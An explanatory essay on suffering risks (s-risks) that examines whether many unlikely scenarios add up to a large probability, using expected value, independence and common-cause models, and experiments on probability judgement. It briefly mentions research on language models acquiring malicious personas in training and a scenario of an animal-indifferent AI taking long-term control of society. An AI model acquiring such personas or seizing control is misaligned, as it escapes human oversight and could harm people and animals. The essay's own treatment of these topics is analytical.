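# Whether many unlikely risks of future suffering add up to a reason for prioritising them

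## What suffering risks are and how expected value weighs them

Suffering risks, or s-risks, are possible future events or processes that would cause far more suffering than has ever occurred on Earth. Most involve things that do not exist yet, such as settlements on other planets or computers that run minds able to feel pain. Brian Tomasik, who writes on how to reduce suffering, more or less coined the term in 2013. Since then, a small group of researchers has argued that preventing s-risks should be a high priority in efforts to improve the long-term future.

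Baumann (2017) argues in *S-risk FAQ* that s-risks can arise in many unrelated ways, so the fact that each one is unlikely does not settle how likely it is that at least one will happen. This is a reply to the many people who reject the scenarios one at a time. They see no reason to spend money on preventing a dictator from ruling several planets for ever, or an industry from running on suffering software, because each seems far-fetched. Whether the reply succeeds depends partly on what counts as an s-risk, and writers use the term in different ways.

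### Three definitions

The word "risk" in "s-risk" means an unwanted event which may or may not occur, one of five technical senses listed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A person can therefore describe an s-risk in detail and still think it has almost no chance of happening.

In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), David Althaus and Lukas Gloor define s-risks as "risks of events that bring about suffering in cosmically significant amounts". By "significant" they mean significant relative to expected future suffering, which is the average amount of suffering across all possible futures, weighted by probability. They exclude suffering that nobody can influence from that average.

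Baumann instead uses a fixed standard, defining an s-risk as something that would bring about vastly more suffering than has existed on Earth so far. In *A typology of s-risks*, Baumann (2018) adds that the amount would have to exceed current suffering by several orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Factory farming falls short of that, although the meat industry was killing about 70 billion land animals a year by 2020.

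The same event can qualify under the fixed yardstick but not the relative one. If all the suffering on Earth so far is one unit, an event that would add 50 units could fairly be called "vastly more", which is the fixed test. Under the relative test, someone who expects the future to contain 1,000 units of avoidable suffering might not call the event significant, because it is a twentieth of that total. Someone who expects two units would. The more pessimistic people become about the future, the larger an event has to be to qualify under the relative yardstick.

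Max Daniel compared s-risks with human extinction in a 2017 talk, published as the Center on Long-Term Risk's *S-risks*. He ranks risks by scope, meaning how many individuals an outcome affects, and severity, meaning how bad it is for each of them. He takes both dimensions from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Daniel illustrates severity with a story from the television series *Black Mirror*, in which an operator puts a digital copy of a woman's mind through months of solitary confinement while only seconds pass for him. The story is not an s-risk because it has only one victim, but Daniel argues that an outcome with an enormous population of such victims would be worse than extinction, because extinction removes everything valuable without adding torment.

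Whether a future is worse than extinction depends on how one weighs its suffering against any happiness it contains. Althaus and Gloor imagine an event that creates 10²⁵ unhappy beings in a future that already holds 10³⁵ happy ones. The unhappy beings would outnumber the people now alive by more than a million billion to one. Althaus and Gloor class the event as an s-risk, even though there would be ten billion happy beings for each unhappy one. Anyone who lets happiness offset suffering at a roughly even rate would much prefer that future to an empty universe, but someone with a suffering-focused view, which gives more weight to preventing suffering than to creating happiness, might not. Knutsson (2025) reports in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters* that the term "s-risk" generally covers mixed futures like this one, as long as they contain vast severe suffering.

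### How the definition changes the probability

How likely s-risks seem depends heavily on how they are defined. In *‘S-risks’*, a 2022 profile for the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Benjamin Hilton considers vastly more suffering than Earth has seen so far a real possibility, especially if the future holds many more individuals living many kinds of lives. But Hilton guesses that outcomes so bad that extinction would be better are very unlikely, much less likely than extinction itself.

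Those two judgements are consistent. Futures that contain vast suffering and are worse than extinction are only some of the futures that contain vast suffering, so they cannot be more probable. How much less probable they are depends on how many of the futures with vast suffering also contain enough happiness to outweigh it, and that is partly a moral question.

The profile gives reasons for and against thinking s-risks are likely, but no figures. People will probably have strong incentives to prevent such outcomes, and agents in general seem to seek happiness and avoid suffering. But technology may let a civilisation settle space and do almost anything it has a motive to do, and people in charge have tolerated mass suffering in slavery and factory farming. 80,000 Hours also warns that it is hard to know how likely s-risks are because so few people have studied them.

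Specialists also disagree about how likely s-risks are. Daniel argued in 2017 that they are not much less likely than extinction caused by artificial intelligence (AI), since they require no technology beyond what people worried about AI already expect. DiGiovanni, in *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, which the same organisation published in 2023, grants that the worst s-risks seem much less likely than human extinction. The two differ partly because DiGiovanni is discussing only the worst cases, whereas Daniel's formal definition requires severe suffering on a cosmic scale and so includes some mixed futures. But Daniel's argument also does not fully support his conclusion. If s-risks and AI extinction need the same technologies, both become possible together, but this does not show how often those technologies would lead to either.

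### How s-risks could come about

Baumann sorts s-risks by their causes into three types.

Incidental s-risks are risks of suffering as a by-product of pursuing some other goal. The most efficient way to achieve the goal causes suffering, and those pursuing it either ignore the suffering or are unwilling to use a less efficient method to avoid it. For example, a future civilisation might run huge numbers of detailed simulations to predict how its rivals will behave, and the simulated individuals might be able to feel pain.

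Agential s-risks come from agents who intend the harm. For example, in an escalating war between powers with very advanced technology, one side might threaten to cause suffering on an enormous scale to make the other yield, and then carry out the threat.

Natural s-risks involve no powerful agent. Wild animals go hungry, fall ill and are killed by predators, and it would be a natural s-risk if lives like that were common on many planets. If humans carried wildlife to other planets, Baumann would class the result as an incidental s-risk. He finds natural s-risks the least worrying of the three kinds, because nobody has observed life elsewhere and he sees little reason to expect a new natural source of suffering on that scale. DiGiovanni is less reassured, because the absence of visible alien civilisations does not show that no other planets have animals.

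Baumann does not assign probabilities to these types. He offers his examples as informed guesses and considers it an open question how future suffering would be distributed across the types. He also classifies the same scenarios by who would suffer (humans, other animals or artificial minds) and by whether anyone has thought of them yet.

### Who works on the subject

In 2022, 80,000 Hours estimated that fewer than 50 people worldwide were working explicitly on reducing s-risks. Two organisations focus mainly on this work.

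The Center on Long-Term Risk, called the Foundational Research Institute when Daniel gave his talk, concentrates on s-risks from advanced AI, especially conflict between AI systems. According to its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025), its researchers spent that year studying how language models pick up malicious personas in training and drafting proposals to help AI systems bargain without catastrophic conflict. Its executive director and then its research director left during the year. The center hoped to raise $400,000 for 2026.

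The Center for Reducing Suffering, which Baumann co-founded, does more work on ethics and on s-risks in general. Its *CRS Fundraiser 2025* (2025) set a goal of $200,000, enough for the equivalent of three full-time staff. Roy-Stang announced that the centre would run a six-week online course on suffering-focused ethics in July and August 2026. Baumann, Daniel, DiGiovanni and Knutsson all have ties to one or other of these organisations, so most of the published case for taking s-risks seriously comes from a small circle of people who already do. Few outsiders have checked their judgements of likelihood, though that does not make their arguments wrong.

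### Credence and expected value

A credence is a person's degree of confidence in a claim, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. Someone with a credence of 0.001 that a dam will burst this year thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that it will. The expected value of an option is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the person's credence that it will happen.

Suppose that a government can afford one of two projects. The first would prevent a harm that is otherwise certain to befall 500 people. The second would remove a 1 in 1,000 chance of the same harm to a million people. Without the second project, the expected number of people harmed by the unlikely event is:

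0.001 × 1,000,000 + 0.999 × 0 = 1,000

The certain harm comes to 1 × 500 = 500. By expected value, the government should choose the second project, even though in 999 cases out of 1,000 the event would not have happened anyway and the money protects nobody. The figure of 1,000 is an average over the possible outcomes, and the event doesn't harm exactly 1,000 people in any of them.

The ranking depends heavily on the credence. The two projects are equal when the chance of the unlikely event is 500 ÷ 1,000,000, or 1 in 2,000. If the true chance were 1 in 4,000, the expected harm would be 250 people and the first project would rank higher. The difference between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 4,000 therefore reverses the decision, though few people have an intuitive sense of it.

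People use sums like this to make real choices. Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, describes his fellow mathematician Jacob Tsimerman's case for bringing mathematicians into AI safety. If they could reduce the probability of extinction by AI by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million, which is roughly the world's population multiplied by 0.001. The sum uses the amount by which the work would lower the risk, not the size of the risk itself.

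In an introductory essay, Baumann (2017) measures the seriousness of a risk as its scope multiplied by its probability, and concludes that s-risks plausibly outweigh present-day suffering in expectation. As in the government's case, an s-risk involving a thousand times as much suffering as exists today outweighs present-day suffering once its probability exceeds 1 in 1,000. At ten times as much suffering, the probability would have to exceed 1 in 10. Baumann notes that s-risks are not necessarily many orders of magnitude larger in scope than present-day suffering. This counts against his conclusion, because an s-risk with a smaller scope needs a higher probability to outweigh present-day suffering.

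Any figure for the scope of an s-risk is also much rougher than a count of people. The government could count the people affected because everyone in the example faces the same harm. An estimate for an s-risk also has to include severity and duration, and to compare the pain of a farmed chicken with that of a simulated mind, if simulated minds can feel pain at all.

An expected value calculation also needs to use one definition of "s-risk" throughout. Someone might give a 1 in 10 chance to a future with ten times the suffering of the present, and a 1 in 10,000 chance to one with a million times the present amount. The first contributes 1 to the expected total (0.1 × 10) and the second contributes 100 (0.0001 × 1,000,000). Multiplying the milder outcome's probability by the extreme outcome's scope gives 100,000, which is about a thousand times too high. These numbers are invented, but the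 mistake is easy to make because "s-risk" can mean either a future with a great deal of suffering or one that is worse than extinction. A critic can make the opposite mistake by showing that the extreme outcome is very unlikely and then dismissing the milder one too.

### What it means to prioritise a risk

Prioritising a cause means giving it scarce money and labour before other causes, which requires more than agreeing that it matters. Knutsson stresses that doing one thing means forgoing another, and adds that measures against one risk may increase a different one. The list in 80,000 Hours' *Updates to our list of the world’s most pressing problems* (2025) reflects the same concern with alternatives, since it covers the issues where additional people can have the greatest positive impact.

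Daniel, who wants more work on s-risks, argues that preventing the worst risks is not necessarily the best thing to do. Even if s-risks are the worst, that alone doesn't make preventing them the priority. "Worst" describes scope and severity, but a sensible choice also depends on a risk's probability, its tractability (how far effort can reduce it) and its neglectedness (how little effort it already receives). If s-risks had zero probability, or if nothing could be done about them, their size would give nobody a reason to work on them.

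80,000 Hours thought in 2022 that work on s-risks could be among the best ways to improve the long-term future, but it knew of fewer high-impact opportunities there than on its top problems. It focused more on extinction partly because it thought outcomes worse than extinction were unlikely. In November 2026, it listed s-risks under "emerging priorities" and put engineered pandemics and factory farming among its "core problems".

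## How many small probabilities make a large one

Baumann's reply to people who reject s-risk scenarios one at a time rests on the claim that s-risks are "disjunctive". A disaster is disjunctive if any one of several events is enough to cause it. A house fire, for example, can start from a candle, a faulty wire or a lightning strike. Baumann makes this claim briefly in his 2017 FAQ, and the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Non-Negligible* defends it at greater length. The essay is undated, but it comes soon after the 2025 fundraising appeal on the Center's blog and was online by 10 February 2026, so it probably dates from that winter.

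### The premises

Neither text sets out this reasoning, the aggregation argument, in steps. Together they contain these:

1. S-risks could come about in many ways that are unrelated to one another.
2. Each way that people have described may be very unlikely, but none is impossible.
3. There are further ways that nobody has thought of.
4. The total probability, meaning the probability that at least one scenario comes about, is therefore well above the probability of any single scenario.
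5. The total probability is too high to ignore.

The combined probability of many unlikely risks can be well above the probability of any one of them and still be tiny, so the last step needs some idea of the probabilities involved. The Center for Reducing Suffering concedes that nobody can calculate the precise probability of an s-risk, but thinks it unreasonable to treat that probability as low enough to neglect. It also finds any cutoff for "low enough" somewhat arbitrary, whether one in a million, a billion or a trillion. Baumann puts the burden of proof on critics, who would have to be highly confident that the probability is negligible.

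The Center for Reducing Suffering wants s-risks to have a place in planning, institutions and research, but denies that they eclipse every other moral concern. In *Facing Up to the Worst* (2025), its advertisement for an introductory course, Baumann accepts that participants may decide s-risks are too unlikely to be a top priority. He asks only that they first consider the different ways the worst outcomes could happen.

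The unforeseen scenarios do some of the work in Baumann's version. He thinks they plausibly make up a significant fraction of s-risks, because people can imagine only a limited range of futures. Medieval knights, he writes in his introduction to the subject, could not have conceived of the atomic bomb. (H. G. Wells did describe atomic bombs in his 1914 novel *The World Set Free*, so people sometimes manage it a few decades ahead.)

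Unforeseen scenarios can only raise the total. If the known scenarios have a combined probability of 1%, the total is 2% if they make up half of the risk and 10% if they make up a tenth. But if their combined probability is 1 in a million, the total is only 1 in 100,000 even if they make up just a tenth of the risk. For unforeseen scenarios to turn a negligible total into a substantial one, their combined probability would have to be thousands of times that of the known ones, and they can't be counted because nobody has thought of them.

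### Why the single scenarios might not be so unlikely

The centre gives three further reasons for concern, based on the probability and scale of the scenarios, which can't be judged from the number of scenarios listed.

The mechanisms that could produce an s-risk are familiar. Tyrants and terrorists have caused vast harm on purpose. Factory farming and the collateral brutality of war cause it through expedience and indifference, and nature causes it through starvation, predation and disease. These match Baumann's agential, incidental and natural types of s-risk, so an s-risk could arise from existing kinds of causes on a far larger scale. The precedents are decent evidence that a civilisation would keep its habits as it grew, but much weaker evidence that it will ever grow large enough for an s-risk.

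The centre's second reason is that every new technological capability gives people more power both to solve problems and to impose suffering. Trains, electricity, mechanised weapons and nuclear fission made possible a kind of warfare that earlier generations could not have imagined, and artificial minds or settlements in space might do the same. Baumann qualifies this in a footnote to his introduction, where he writes that advanced technology will make everything easier, so this greater power is a reason to expect suffering only if someone has a motive to use it badly.

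Baumann thinks indifference is enough to lead people to cause suffering. Most people do not approve of animal suffering as such, yet factory farming exists because it is feasible and profitable. He sees some merit in the optimistic reply that suffering will become easier to avoid as technology improves, and that people care about it at least a little. He mentions that cultured meat could make animal farming obsolete. But he expects societies to keep choosing the most economically efficient solution, often regardless of how much suffering it involves.

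The last reason is population. If the future population were a million times today's eight billion, a disaster that reached one being in a thousand would harm eight trillion, a thousand times the number of people now alive. A fairly ordinary failure of government could then count as an s-risk by Baumann's fixed standard. He points out that the balance of happiness over suffering may improve in a larger civilisation while the absolute amount of suffering still rises. Population growth therefore raises the probability of vast suffering more than it raises the probability of a future worse than extinction.

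### Independent scenarios

Two scenarios are independent if learning that one has happened would not change the probability of the other. Suppose there are n independent scenarios, each with probability p. The chance of avoiding any one of them is 1 − p. The chance of avoiding all of them is 1 − p multiplied by itself n times, and the total probability is whatever remains:

total probability = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

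The centre makes the same point in words: "to win (avoid an s-risk) we must win every way".

If 1,000 independent scenarios each have a probability of 1 in 100,000, the chance of avoiding any one of them is 0.99999, and the chance of avoiding all of them is 0.99999 to the power of 1,000, or about 0.99005. The chance that at least one occurs is therefore about 1%, which is a large risk by everyday standards. Lewis (2022) observes in *Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian* that people routinely act to prevent, or insure against, risks of one in a million.

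With 5,000 independent scenarios at 1 in 10,000 each, the probability that at least one happens is about 39%. Adding the probabilities would give 50%, which is too high because addition counts a future more than once if more than one scenario happens in it. In the example of 1,000 scenarios at 1 in 100,000 each, such futures are so rare that addition is almost exact.

If each of the 1,000 scenarios instead had a probability of 1 in a billion, the total would be 1 in a million, and it would take about ten million such scenarios to reach 1%. The number of scenarios alone therefore doesn't show that the total is large. A list of the same length with each scenario at 1 in 100,000 would have a total ten thousand times as large. Long lists also cause errors of judgement.

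The formula gives some support to Baumann's point about the burden of proof. A critic who accepts that there are 1,000 independent scenarios, but puts their combined probability below 1 in a million, has to believe that they average less than about 1 in a billion each. Assigning such a low probability to, say, a lasting world dictatorship requires great confidence that it won't happen.

But the critic need not accept the number 1,000, because the length of a list depends partly on the partition, the way someone divides possible futures into separate scenarios. A person who gives a lasting world dictatorship a 1 in 10,000 chance could divide it into ten kinds of regime at 1 in 100,000 each. This would add nine entries to the list without changing the total. The total would rise only if the person mistakenly gave each of the ten regimes the 1 in 10,000 chance that belonged to the dictatorship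 as a whole.

The scenarios may also have very different probabilities. One scenario at 1 in 1,000 and another 999 at 1 in a billion each total about 1.001 in 1,000, so the 999 add almost nothing. The centre says that the combined chance is "significantly higher" than the chance of each scenario. That is true if many scenarios have similar probabilities, but not if one accounts for nearly all of the total.

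### Scenarios that share a cause

The centre describes the pathways to an s-risk as independent. As evidence, it says that a discovery that digital minds are impossible would not directly address the risks from industrialised animal exploitation or authoritarian control. This shows that ruling out one scenario does not rule out all the others. But the pathways are independent only if no scenario affects the probability of any other, which is a much stronger condition.

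Without any assumption about how the scenarios are related, one can still say that the total lies between two limits:

largest single probability ≤ total probability ≤ sum of the probabilities

The lower limit holds because any one scenario is enough for an s-risk. In a disjunctive model, a disaster is at least as probable as each condition that could cause it, according to the EA Forum's *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* (2022). The total equals the lower limit when the less likely scenarios happen only in futures where the most likely one also happens. It equals the upper limit when no two scenarios can happen together, because adding their probabilities then counts no future twice.

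If 1,000 scenarios each have a probability of 1 in 100,000, the probability that at least one occurs is between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 100 (1%). If the scenarios are independent, it is 0.995%, just below the upper limit. Dropping the assumption of independence can therefore raise the probability only slightly, but can lower it nearly a thousandfold.

Some risks on a real list exclude each other, and some depend on a shared condition. In *The Animal Gap in AI Governance* (2026), Stewart describes three ways in which powerful AI could lock in harm to animals. An AI indifferent to animals might take long-term control of society, a few people might use AI to set up a permanent world government, or AI might leave animal advocates too poor and too busy to campaign. A permanent AI ruler and a permanent human government exclude each other, which pushes the chance of at least one of the three happening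 towards the sum of their separate chances. But all three need powerful AI, so none would happen without it. Stewart calls them "overlapping" and does not treat them as independent.

Suppose that all 1,000 scenarios depend on a common cause, such as the invention of a particular technology, which has a probability of 1 in 10,000. If it occurs, each scenario has a 10% chance of happening, and if it does not, none of them can happen. Each scenario then has a probability of 0.0001 × 0.1 = 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000, as before. But the probability that at least one happens is now at most 1 in 10,000, about a hundredth of what it was when the scenarios were independent. If the common cause does occur, about 100 of the scenarios happen together.

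Most s-risk scenarios depend on a chain of conditions. For software to suffer on a vast scale, computers must be able to host minds, someone must build such minds in huge numbers, the minds must suffer severely, their owners must ignore it, and nobody must later stop it. The EA Forum entry calls this kind of model conjunctive, because the disaster needs all the conditions. It is therefore at most as probable as the least likely of them. If each of the five steps has a 1 in 10 chance, given the steps before it, the scenario has a probability of 1 in 100,000.

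Suppose that each of the 1,000 scenarios has five such steps, that some of these steps are common to all of them, and that the other steps are independent from one scenario to the next. The total then depends on how many steps they share:

| Steps common to all 1,000 scenarios | Probability of the common steps | Chance of each scenario given those steps | Total probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1 in 100,000 | 0.995% |
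| 1 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.95% |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.63% |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.10% |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 | 0.01% |
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 | certain | 0.001% |

If the scenarios share one step, the total hardly changes, but if they share four, it is the same as in the single-technology case. The effect depends on how improbable the shared part is. If all the scenarios needed a condition with a 50% chance, and were otherwise independent, the total would still be 0.99%.

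The most obvious condition that s-risks share is scale. The Center for Reducing Suffering gives spread to other planets as an example of how suffering could become large enough. In his introduction, Baumann says space settlement will probably become feasible if technological progress continues, but he leaves open whether many people will want it. Humanity also has to survive. Baumann cites an estimate from the Global Priorities Project, a research group, that the chance of extinction or collapse is 19%, which he thinks is too high. Even at 19%, humanity would have an 81% chance of avoiding both, so this condition barely limits the total probability.

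If Baumann is right that the conditions s-risks share are fairly likely, the risks' dependence on them barely weakens his argument. But a critic who thinks that every s-risk requires space settlement, and that settlement has a 1 in 10,000 chance, can put the total probability of s-risks at no more than 1 in 10,000, however many are listed. Baumann and this critic would do better to argue about how likely space settlement is than about the thousand scenarios.

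Technology and population, the centre's supporting reasons, also raise the probability of many scenarios at once, which makes the scenarios less independent. If, as optimists hope, people are kind enough to avoid suffering when they have the means, many incidental s-risks would disappear together, so these are not fully independent either. Baumann observes that risks from escalating conflicts or malice would remain. The list therefore probably falls into several groups, each with its own cause.

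Suppose the 1,000 scenarios form ten independent groups of 100, and each group depends on its own condition, which has a probability of 1 in 10,000. If that condition holds, each scenario in the group again has a 10% chance. The total probability is now about 1 in 1,000, ten times as high as with one common condition and a tenth of what it would be if all the scenarios were independent. The total here depends largely on the number of separate conditions. The centre's example of digital minds, farmed animals and authoritarian rule gives good reason to think there is more than one such condition, but it does not show that there are hundreds.

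### Total probability and expected harm

A common cause can lower the probability that at least one of the risks occurs a hundredfold without changing the expected harm. Suppose, for example, that two scenarios each have a 10% chance of occurring and would each cause 100 units of suffering.

Suppose two scenarios each have a 10% chance of happening, and each would cause 100 units of suffering. If they are independent, there is a 1% chance of both and an 18% chance of exactly one, so the expected harm is 0.01 × 200 + 0.18 × 100 = 20 units. If they always happen together, it is 0.10 × 200 = 20. If they can never happen together, it is 0.20 × 100 = 20. The chance of at least one scenario happening is 19%, 10% and 20% respectively, but the expected harm is the same because the more often the scenarios happen together, the less likely a bad future is and the worse it is on average.

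The same holds for 1,000 scenarios at 1 in 100,000 each. If each would cause a million units of suffering, the expected harm is 1,000 × 0.00001 × 1,000,000 = 10,000 units. If the scenarios all depend on the single common condition, which has a probability of 1 in 10,000, an average of 100 occur when it holds. The expected harm is then 0.0001 × 100 × 1,000,000, which is again 10,000 units.

This works only if the harms add, and they might not, because two disasters can have the same victims. If the 100 scenarios that come about together would torment the same beings, and any one scenario would make them suffer as much as they can, the 100 may be no worse than one. The expected harm in the common-cause case then drops to 0.0001 × 1,000,000 = 100 units. Disasters can also make each other worse, in which case clustering raises the expected harm.

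Some moral views also deny that harms always add up. Francis (2024), in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, discusses partial aggregation, the view that many somewhat less serious harms can outweigh a serious one, but no number of trivial harms can. A scenario of mild discomfort for trillions of beings might therefore count for little. This reasoning does not apply to severe suffering, and Francis argues that it is sometimes right to prevent a small risk of serious harm to many people rather than certain harm of the same kind to a few.

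When some scenarios are much worse than others, adding the milder ones can also greatly increase the total probability while barely changing the expected harm. Suppose that each of the 1,000 scenarios has a probability of 1 in 100,000, and that one would cause a billion units of suffering while the other 999 would cause a thousand units each. The worst scenario contributes 10,000 units to the expected harm, and all the others together contribute about 10. If the scenarios are independent, including the 999 milder ones raises the total probability from 0.001% to about 1%, but raises the expected harm by only about 0.1%.

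It is an open question whether the real distribution is that lopsided. Baumann thinks the worst outcomes may well account for most expected suffering, but is unsure how concentrated that suffering is. *On fat-tailed distributions and s-risks*, from the Center for Reducing Suffering, considers distributions in which extreme disasters are rare but still likely enough to matter a great deal. It argues that even then, most expected suffering need not come from one source, or even from a few.

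Someone who simply maximises expected value does not need a high total probability. A scenario with a probability of 1 in 100,000 adds the same amount to the expected value whether or not there are 999 others. Baumann also uses expected value to measure how serious a risk is.

The total probability matters when arguing with people who ignore sufficiently small risks. Baumann's introduction addresses readers who find it counterintuitive to focus on a negligible probability merely because the stakes are astronomical. Without asking them to give up that intuition, he replies that the probability of s-risks is not negligible. Dependence between scenarios can determine whether these readers take the risks seriously. Someone who ignores risks below 1 in 1,000, and applies that threshold to the list as a whole, would take the 1,000 independent scenarios seriously at about 1 in 100 but dismiss the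 1,000 scenarios with a common cause at 1 in 10,000, even though the expected harm is the same.

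## How people judge the probability of a long list of scenarios

A list of 1,000 scenarios at 1 in 100,000 each is an invented example. To calculate the total for real scenarios, someone has to estimate the probabilities by judgement, because no s-risk has ever happened and there are no records to count. Psychologists have studied how people estimate probabilities for more familiar lists, such as the reasons a car might not start. The totals people give depend on how the list is written, even when it covers the same possibilities.

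### Chains of conditions

Someone judging the scenario of suffering software might put these numbers on its five conditions and multiply them:

| Condition | Probability, given the conditions above it | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Computers can host minds that feel pain | 30% | 30% |
| People make such minds in vast numbers | 20% | 6% |
| Many of those minds suffer severely | 10% | 0.6% |
| Their owners ignore the suffering | 30% | 0.18% |
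| Nobody stops it before it reaches the scale of an s-risk | 20% | 0.036% |

The result is about 1 in 2,800. None of the conditions looks absurd, and their average probability is 22%, so a reader who judges by general impression could easily give the scenario a probability hundreds of times too high.

Extra detail makes this worse. Suppose the minds are characters in a war game, and the company that runs it goes bankrupt without switching the servers off. If that version accounts for 1 in 20 of the futures in which the scenario happens, its probability is about 1 in 56,000. This version is easier to picture than the general scenario, but it can't be more probable. Psychologists use the term "conjunction fallacy" for the mistake of judging a combination of events to be more probable than one of its parts.

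People tend to judge an event likely if they can easily imagine or recall examples of it, which is called the availability heuristic. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, warn that just discussing an unlikely hazard may therefore make it seem riskier, whatever the evidence shows. They mention geneticists who publicly discussed the remote risks of recombinant DNA and soon regretted it, because the scariest scenarios got the most publicity.

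Multiplying can also give too low an answer. The 30% and 20% at the end of the table are meant for a society that has already made vast numbers of suffering minds. Such a society may well be indifferent to them, in which case 80% and 60% might be fairer, and the product rises eightfold to about 1 in 350. Engineers have made the same mistake with safety systems, treating safeguards as independent and so underestimating the chance of a disaster. Slovic and his co-authors cite the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, where a single fire damaged all five emergency core cooling systems because their control cables ran too close together.

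Longer lists also magnify errors in judging each entry. Someone who never gives a condition more than 99% will put the chance that all 100 conditions in a chain hold at 37% or less, even if each is practically certain. If they never give a scenario less than 1%, they will put the chance that at least one of 100 independent scenarios happens at 63% or more, even if each is practically impossible. If each scenario were instead given the software scenario's probability of 1 in 2,800, that chance would be only 3.5%.

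### Branches missing from the list

A fault tree is a diagram that traces a failure back to its possible causes. In an experiment published in 1978, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein gave college students a fault tree for a car that will not start. The full version had six branches (the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition, other engine problems, and mischief) and a seventh for all other problems. Some students saw a version that left out three of the six. Every student estimated how many of every 100 starting failures came from each branch they could see.

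Students with a shortened tree should have given "all other problems" everything that students with the full tree gave to that category and the missing branches together. They fell far short, and so did professional mechanics with about 15 years of experience on average:

| Group shown a shortened tree | Missing branches | Share given to "all other problems" | Share it should have received |
|---|---|---|---|
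| 29 students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, other engine problems | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 21.5% | 44.1% |

When branches were removed from the tree, the students and mechanics attributed most of those branches' share of failures to the branches that remained. For example, students attributed 26% of failures to the battery when they saw the full tree, and 43% when the starting, ignition and mischief branches were removed. In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also gave a lower overall probability that a car would fail to start.

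In a later experiment, reported in *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who knew more about the subject of the tree were more accurate than people who knew less, but even they did not adjust fully for the missing branches.

This supports Baumann's point about s-risks that nobody has foreseen. Anyone who ends a list of s-risks with "or something else" will probably give that entry too little probability. The students gave the last entry in their list about a third of the probability they should have, and the mechanics about half, so a similar error with s-risks would call for doubling or tripling the unforeseen part. That would not make a negligible total substantial. But the error may be a different size for s-risks, because drivers already know that an ignition can fail, whereas the unforeseen s-risks are unknown to everyone.

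The experiment also measures consistency rather than accuracy, because the 46.8% standard comes from other students, who may themselves have been wrong about cars. Mechanics who saw the full tree blamed the battery for 41% of failures, compared with the students' 26%.

### Support theory

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed a general account of such results in *Support Theory* (1994). In their account, people attach probabilities to descriptions of events and not to the events themselves. Each description has a degree of support, which is roughly how strong the evidence for it seems. If A and B are the only two possibilities, the judged probability of A is its share of the total support:

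judged probability of A = s(A) ÷ (s(A) + s(B))

Here s(A) is the support for A. If someone "unpacks" A by replacing a general description with a list of the separate cases it covers, the combined support for the cases is usually greater than s(A). Suppose "an s-risk happens" has a support of 1 and "no s-risk happens" has a support of 99, so the judged probability of an s-risk is 1%. If someone then lists three kinds of s-risk, each with a support of 0.7, their combined support is 2.1 and the judged probability rises to 2.1 ÷ 101.1, or about 2%, although the person has learned nothing about the future.

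Unpacking "no s-risk" has the opposite effect. Suppose someone lists ways the future could go without an s-risk, such as early extinction, a civilisation that never leaves Earth, or a kind civilisation that does. If this raises the support for "no s-risk" to 150, the judged probability of an s-risk falls to about 0.7%. Lists of s-risks seldom come with a list of these alternatives.

Koehler and Tversky, with two colleagues, tested the theory on medical judgements in *Probability Judgment in Medicine* (Redelmeier et al., 1995). They asked 59 junior doctors at Stanford about a 22-year-old woman with pain in the lower right of her abdomen. Half estimated the probabilities of gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above", and gave "none of the above" 50% on average. The other half had a list that also named appendicitis, a kidney infection and pelvic inflammatory disease, and they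 gave those three and "none of the above" a combined 69%. The doctors put the probability of gastroenteritis at 31% with the short list and 16% with the long one.

Redelmeier and colleagues then described a 67-year-old man with a heart attack to 52 expert physicians in Tel Aviv, and asked each of them about only one of four outcomes:

| Outcome | Average probability |
|---|---|
| Dies during this stay in hospital | 14% |
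| Leaves hospital but dies within a year | 26% |
| Lives for between one and ten years | 55% |
| Lives for more than ten years | 69% |

Exactly one of these must happen, so the figures should add up to 100%, but they add up to 164%. Adding up separate judgements of s-risk scenarios could inflate the total in the same way.

The inflation comes from the number of cases, not merely from asking people about one of them. When 149 medical students considered the same patient, half estimated the chance that he would survive his hospital stay and half the chance that he would die. The averages were 78% and 21%, which add up to 99%. Someone who asks only whether an s-risk will happen therefore avoids this error, but can still forget ways it might happen.

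Redelmeier and colleagues give two explanations for the effect of unpacking. A list can remind people of possibilities they had overlooked, or it can draw more attention to possibilities they had already considered. Reminding a doctor of appendicitis is useful when a patient has that kind of pain. But doctors would not need reminding that a heart patient might live for another five years, and all four groups who judged the heart case gave figures higher than the published frequencies. If a reader thinks s-risks are more probable after seeing Baumann's examples, the increase could be a correction, a distortion or some of each, and the reader cannot tell which from its size.

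Unpacking can change decisions as well as estimates. Redelmeier's team asked 148 medical students whether they would order a brain scan for a woman with lupus who had a fever and headache. When the description named only sinusitis as a possible diagnosis, 20% would have ordered the scan. When it also named four more serious conditions, 32% would have. The scan may well have been the better choice for this patient, so the longer list did not necessarily make the students' decisions worse.

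The researchers advise doctors to break broad categories into specific possibilities and to compare possibilities at similar levels of detail. For s-risks, this would mean describing futures without vast suffering as carefully as those with it.

### When a list lowers the estimate

Later experiments showed that unpacking a category does not always raise its judged probability. Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2004), in *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment*, found that naming typical cases had no effect and that naming atypical ones lowered the estimate. For example, people gave a lower probability to death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis, or any other disease" than to death from "a disease", though both descriptions cover the same deaths. Sloman's explanation is that people think of the named cases instead of the more typical ones that would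 otherwise have come to mind, so the whole category seems less likely if the named cases seem unlikely.

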